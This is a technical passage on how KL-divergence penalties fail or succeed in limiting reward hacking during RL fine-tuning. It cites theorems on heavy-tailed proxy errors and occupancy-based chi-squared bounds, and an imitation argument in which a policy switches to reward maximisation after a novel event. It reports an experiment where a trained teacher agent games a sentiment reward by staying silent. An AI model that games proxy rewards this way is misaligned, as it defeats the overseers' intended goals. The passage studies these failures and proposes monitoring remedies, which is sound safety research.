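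*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed proxy as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious component. The exponential then splits into two factors, one for each component, and the spurious factor can dominate. In an appendix example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

### When a hack pays for itself

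Suppose the reference policy uses some hack with probability p, and the hack earns G more total reward than ordinary behaviour. The penalised policy multiplies the odds of the hack by e^(G/β), so it uses the hack more than half the time once G/β exceeds about ln(1/p). This threshold is the KL divergence from the reference policy that would result from always using the hack.

Suppose the hack works like the door in the hallway, with a one-time KL penalty and a gain at every step. With p equal to one in a million, a gain of 0.1 per step and β = 1, the total gain matches the penalty after about 138 steps. The best policy changes abruptly around that point, from using the hack 2% of the time in a 100-step episode to 98.5% of the time in a 180-step episode.

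A hack that needs unusual actions throughout the episode is much harder to make profitable:

| What the hack requires | KL cost over T steps | Break-even length at 0.1 per step and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One action that the reference takes once in a million runs | 13.8 | 138 steps |
| Five actions in a row that the reference takes 1% of the time each | 23.0 | 230 steps |
| An action at every step that the reference takes 1% of the time | 4.6 × T | None |

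In the last row, each step adds 0.1 reward and 4.6 nats of penalty, so a longer episode doesn't help. The best policy only raises the probability of the action from 1% to 1.1%. An action-level penalty is therefore fairly reliable against behaviour that looks strange at every step, such as a language model writing gibberish, but much less reliable against a single strange decision with lasting benefits.

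As with token averages, dividing only the KL by the number of steps weakens the penalty, so the one-off hack is penalized less as the episode gets longer.

### The price of a rare outcome

A policy doesn't have to use a hack every time for it to matter. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in a billion under the reference. The table shows the smallest KL that raises it to various levels, alongside the χ² divergence and the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

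| New probability | KL in nats | χ² divergence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.013 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10% | 1.7 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 100% | 20.7 | 1 billion | 1 billion |

KL is an average over the trained policy's own behaviour, so rare outcomes get little weight. If training raises an outcome's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, that outcome adds only 1% of the logarithm of the ten-million-fold increase, or 0.16 nats. The slight fall in the probability of everything else brings the total down to 0.15. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.015 units of reward. Such a small penalty hardly matters if the outcome is a mild nuisance, but if it is an irreversible accident, the increase is a disaster that barely shows in the summed KL.

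As the table shows, the penalty for making a rare outcome more likely grows much faster under χ² than under KL. This difference is separate from whether we compare actions or visited states. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a region instead of a billionth, the KL between the state visitation distributions is also only about 0.15 nats.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen when rare outcomes have very high proxy rewards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper models the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and its result depends on how quickly extreme values become rarer.

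A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(-sx) with s > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, Kwa and colleagues prove that there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL from the reference. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and the KL shrinks to zero as t grows.

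Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A policy that raises the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. A policy that instead raises the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With a light-tailed reward, a policy can't gain this much with so little divergence. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x), any policy that raised the average by 15 would have a divergence of at least 12.2 nats.

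In the heavy-tailed case, if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL close to zero can raise the average true reward above the reference policy's by only a vanishing amount. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because optimisation produces an enormous proxy reward and no real improvement. It isn't necessarily reward hacking as Laidlaw and co-authors define it, which requires the true reward to fall below the reference policy's.

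The result shows that low-KL policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are only one family among many with high scores, and think it more likely that both the reward and the KL would grow during training. A rare, enormous reward also has to occur during training before it can influence the policy, and developers could notice such an outlier in their logs.

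Their tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores for the written texts looked roughly normal, but one reward model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, because the Llama model gave the sequence an extremely low probability. These tests measured the proxy reward rather than its errors, and light tails in the proxy suggest but don't prove light tails in the errors.

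Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty lets the true reward rise without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates confident answers makes larger errors on confident answers that are wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a similar model without a KL penalty. It finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed, but if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies the possible effects by strength.

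A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed result, but the bound has to be low compared with β to keep hacks rare. Suppose the bound is 10, a hack reaches it, β is 1 and the reference policy uses the hack once in a billion runs. The best policy then uses it about once in 45,000 runs. If the bound is 1,000 and the hack still reaches it, the best policy uses the hack practically every time.

Zhang and colleagues replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that weight large probability ratios more heavily as the order increases. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order depends only on the largest ratio. For orders above 1, they prove that limiting the divergence also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, if the probability of a reward above x falls at least as fast as a decaying exponential in some positive power of x. This condition covers many heavy-tailed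 rewards, but not power laws like 1/x³. Limiting χ² still limits the rise in that example because the variance is finite. At a χ² divergence of 1, the average can rise by at most one standard deviation, or 0.87.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on scores from a small reward model (the proxy) and evaluated it with a larger one. Because ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, they raised the scores to powers of up to 10, which keeps the ranking but exaggerates the extremes. With a KL penalty, the larger model's score then no longer rose steadily with the proxy score. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the relationship was smoother and closer to a steady rise. However, they kept β at 1 for every order, and Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so part of the difference may come from a stronger penalty.

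### Theorem A.5 and the averaged penalty

The examples with rare outcomes show that KL can be too lenient. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a more general result about action-level penalties in Theorem A.5 of *Correlated Proxies*. It covers every f-divergence, which is an average of some convex function of the probability ratio. KL and χ² are both f-divergences. The penalty can be any strictly increasing function of the f-divergence averaged over discounted steps. For every such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference on the penalised proxy objective but earns less true reward.

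The environment has four states, and only the third offers a real choice. There, the agent can stay or move to the fourth state for good. The rewards depend only on the state:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Share of the reference policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1+r)/4 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | (1+r)/4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | (1−r)/4 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | (1−r)/4 |

The proxy and true rewards agree in the first two states and disagree in the others, so their correlation under the reference policy is exactly r. The reference policy leaves the third state with probability 1−γ per step. The other policy doubles this probability, so it spends more time in the fourth state. As a result, its proxy reward rises and its true reward falls by the same amount.

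With r = 0.5 and KL as the divergence, the numbers are:

| γ | Average KL | Discounted summed KL | Fall in true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0038 | 0.038 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | 0.00033 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.000032 | 0.032 | 0.083 |

As γ approaches 1, the average KL goes to zero, while the summed KL settles at 0.032 nats and the loss at 0.083. As with Proposition 3.1, the proof first fixes the penalty function, then chooses a γ close enough to 1 to make the penalty smaller than the gain in proxy reward. For a penalty of 10 times the average KL, this method gives a γ of about 0.982, an effective horizon of 55 steps. For a penalty of 1,000 times the average KL, the horizon is about 5,500 steps.

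The example therefore depends on averaging the KL. If the designer instead subtracts a multiple of the summed KL from the average return, the penalty no longer vanishes. At horizons this long, any coefficient above 2.6 makes the penalty exceed the gain from the doubling. Penalizing the summed KL is equivalent to penalizing the average KL with a β that grows in proportion to the effective horizon.

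A penalty proportional to the summed KL can limit the loss in true return if its coefficient is large, but it can't prevent the loss entirely. For small changes to the policy, the gain in proxy reward is proportional to the change, while the KL is proportional to its square, so a small enough change still increases the penalized reward. At a coefficient of 10, for example, a policy that moves on only 10% more often than the reference gets a higher penalized reward than the reference, even though its true return is about 0.012 lower.

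A penalty on the square root of the summed KL can prevent it. Put both rewards on a scale where they have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let B be the range of the error, defined as the proxy minus r times the true reward. Pinsker's inequality then gives

r × (gain in true reward) ≥ (gain in proxy reward) − B · √(K/2),

where K is the discounted summed KL. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. In the four-state example with r = 0.5, B is 3 and the doubling has a K of 0.032, so the formula subtracts 0.38 from a gain of 0.083 and correctly gives no assurance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the horizon enters through K. The guarantee is strict, though. With B = 3, a proxy gain of one standard deviation counts as real only if K is below 0.22 nats for the whole run.

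### Theorem 5.1 and the χ² divergence between occupancies

The method that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend compares occupancies and uses χ² instead of KL. Their Theorem 5.1 states that, with both rewards on the same scale as before,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √((1−r²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is the divergence of the trained policy's state-action occupancy from the reference's.

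The proof also starts from the error, whose variance under the reference policy is 1−r² because the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in occupancy can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times the square root of the χ² divergence. Any gain in proxy reward beyond this must come from the true reward. The proof depends only on the error's variance, so it still holds when a few states have enormous errors, if the reference policy seldom visits them.

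At r = 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, the formula subtracts 0.6 from the proxy gain. The proxy gain is at most 1 at that divergence, so the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations.

In the four-state environment, the state-only version of the theorem applies because the rewards don't depend on the action. A policy that shifts a share δ of its time from the third state to the fourth gains 2δ in proxy reward. At r = 0.5, the term subtracted in the theorem is 3.46δ, so the result is negative for any δ > 0. The horizon doesn't appear in this calculation because the occupancies already account for it.

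The theorem's coverage condition requires the reference policy to have some probability of visiting every state-action pair that the trained policy visits. If the trained policy reaches a state that the reference never visits, the χ² divergence is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the new state is an excellent one. The theorem is nearly as restrictive about states that the reference almost never visits. If the trained policy spends 1% of its time in a state where the reference spends a billionth, χ² rises to 100,000, and at r = 0.8 the theorem then subtracts about 190 standard deviations.

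Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee never rises above zero. A cautious designer would then keep the reference policy and miss the improvement. The right coefficient also depends on r, which a designer can't calculate without knowing the true reward in at least some states. In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer can't do when the true reward is unknown.

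### When the reference is an imitation

All these guarantees take the reference policy as given. In practice, the reference is often a model trained to imitate people, and a policy can stay close to the model while behaving differently from the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a human operator never presses a certain button, but the model imitating the operator presses it 1% of the time. A trained policy that also presses it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite KL divergence from the operator.

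Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs and updates the weights as demonstrations arrive. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the demonstrations, and add an instruction to maximise reward once some event has happened for the first time.
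2. Because the event hasn't happened yet, the modified hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the original.
3. If the instruction takes n extra bits, the modified hypothesis keeps at least 1/2ⁿ of the original's weight.
4. A policy that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore has a KL of at most about 0.69n nats from the imitator.

If the instruction took 20 bits, the divergence would be 13.9 nats, about the same as for the turn on the coastal road. Real instructions would be longer, since they have to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. But the divergence is the same for an episode of 100 steps as for one of a million, whether or not the demonstrator would ever behave that way. More demonstrations help only by including the simplest new events, so that the instruction has to describe a more complex one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity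 of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No one can run this ideal imitator, so an experiment tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student in a conversation, and the trained agent played the teacher. An automatic sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies sounded, which gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1. The reference was Mixtral without this training. Each episode ended at 256 tokens, and the design of the policy network kept the summed KL within 10 or 20 nats.

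With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the agent's silence left room for many such replies. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. It used most of its KL budget at the start to establish the pattern. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added little KL. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

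Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agents in 84.7%. Averaged over the 256 tokens, the two limits are only 0.08 and 0.04 nats per token. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes but kept the total KL limit the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, although the average KL per token fell. They conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL. They had also tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but found it hard to tune because either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing.

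The silence could be a failure of the imitation or of the KL limit. A summed KL of 10 nats is enough to make behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The experiment also used only seven training runs, one of which they discarded because its agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that a simple, repetitive pattern adds little KL divergence once it has begun, but it doesn't test whether a model would switch to maximising reward after a new event.

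One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a human for help. If the operator never presses the button under one plausible hypothesis, the imitator gives pressing it zero probability, so the penalty for pressing it is infinite. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, a policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. No practical version exists yet, and an agent kept close to this imitator would sometimes have to stop and wait for help.

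### Where action-level KL is enough

Action-level KL is easy to compute, and it rules out anything the reference policy could never do, because a single action with zero probability under that policy would make the penalty infinite.

Total variation distance is useful for describing a shift, but as a penalty it does not account for how often the reference takes an action. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a designer limits total variation distance instead of KL divergence, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the reference is perfect. Moving 5% of the probability to an action adds 0.05 to the distance whether the reference takes that action often or never, so the policy moves all of that probability to the action with the highest proxy score.

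In short tasks with a bounded score, the KL penalty can be strong enough to limit reward hacking. Suppose a language model writes one response that scores between 0 and 1, and β multiplies the summed KL. The best policy under this penalty raises the odds of a hack by a factor of at most e^(1/β). At β = 0.05 that factor is about 485 million, so the policy uses the hack less than half the time if the hack's reference probability is below about one in 485 million. The penalty gives little protection against hacks that the reference already uses fairly often, such as flattery.

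The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues fit this account. In their language-model task, which has a single response, the median true reward was 16.8 with an action-level KL penalty, 16.4 for the reference and 9.2 without any penalty. In both the glucose task and the pandemic simulation, they report that no action-level penalty improved on the reference. An action-level penalty did work in their traffic simulation, so a long horizon doesn't always make it fail.

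### Remedies for long tasks

Reporting the summed and maximum KL takes almost no extra work, since training code already computes the terms. Together they reveal a one-off hack that the average hides. As a rough break-even test, a developer can also multiply the sum by β and compare the result with the policy's total reward gain. If the gain is many times larger than the penalty, the penalty barely constrained the policy, although the comparison doesn't show whether the gain was legitimate.

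If β grows with the horizon, the penalty for the one-off hack stays larger than the reward it gains. With a gain of 0.1 per step and a reference probability of one in a million, β has to exceed 7.2 for 1,000 steps and 72 for 10,000. But a larger β also suppresses useful changes that have to be made at every step. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between two actions at each step, and one gives 0.1 more reward. The best policy takes that action 52.5% of the time at β = 1, but only 50.3% at β = 7.2. Neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues tested this kind of scaling in their experiments, so the case for it rests on calculations like these.

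A cap on probability ratios protects better against rare disasters. If no trajectory can become more than 100 times as likely as under the reference, no event can either, including a visit to a particular state. An outcome with a probability of one in a billion under the reference can then rise to at most one in 10 million, whatever the proxy rewards. The cap has to apply to whole trajectories because the ratios at each step multiply. A limit of 1.01 per step allows a ratio of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

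One simple way to impose a cap is to draw n complete responses from the reference and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This makes any response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the heavy-tailed rewards their theory covers, the proxy reward then grows only as a power of ln n. Cohen and colleagues mention a related approach called quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random from the top fraction of what the reference would do. A cap also limits good outcomes. If the cap is 100, a solution that the reference finds once in 10,000 attempts appears at most 1% of the time. An agent that acts in the real world also can't carry out 100 runs and keep only the best, so it would need a simulator to select among them.

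The most direct remedy for a shift in visited states is to monitor the states. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and its output estimates the log ratio of their occupancies. They lower the reward where the trained policy goes much more often than the reference policy, and alternate between updating the network and the trained policy. A developer could also use such a network to flag unfamiliar states for review without changing the reward.

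The accuracy of a network trained to compare the states two policies visit depends on the samples. With 10,000 independent samples from each policy, a region that takes up 1% of the trained policy's time appears about 100 times, and the network can learn that the reference never went there. A region that takes up one part in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The network also can't distinguish a state that the reference visits once in a million steps from one it never visits, because both are usually missing from the reference's samples. The action probabilities can help, since they show how unlikely an action was even if the reference never took it in the sample. Monitoring both action probabilities and visited states therefore covers more cases than monitoring either alone.
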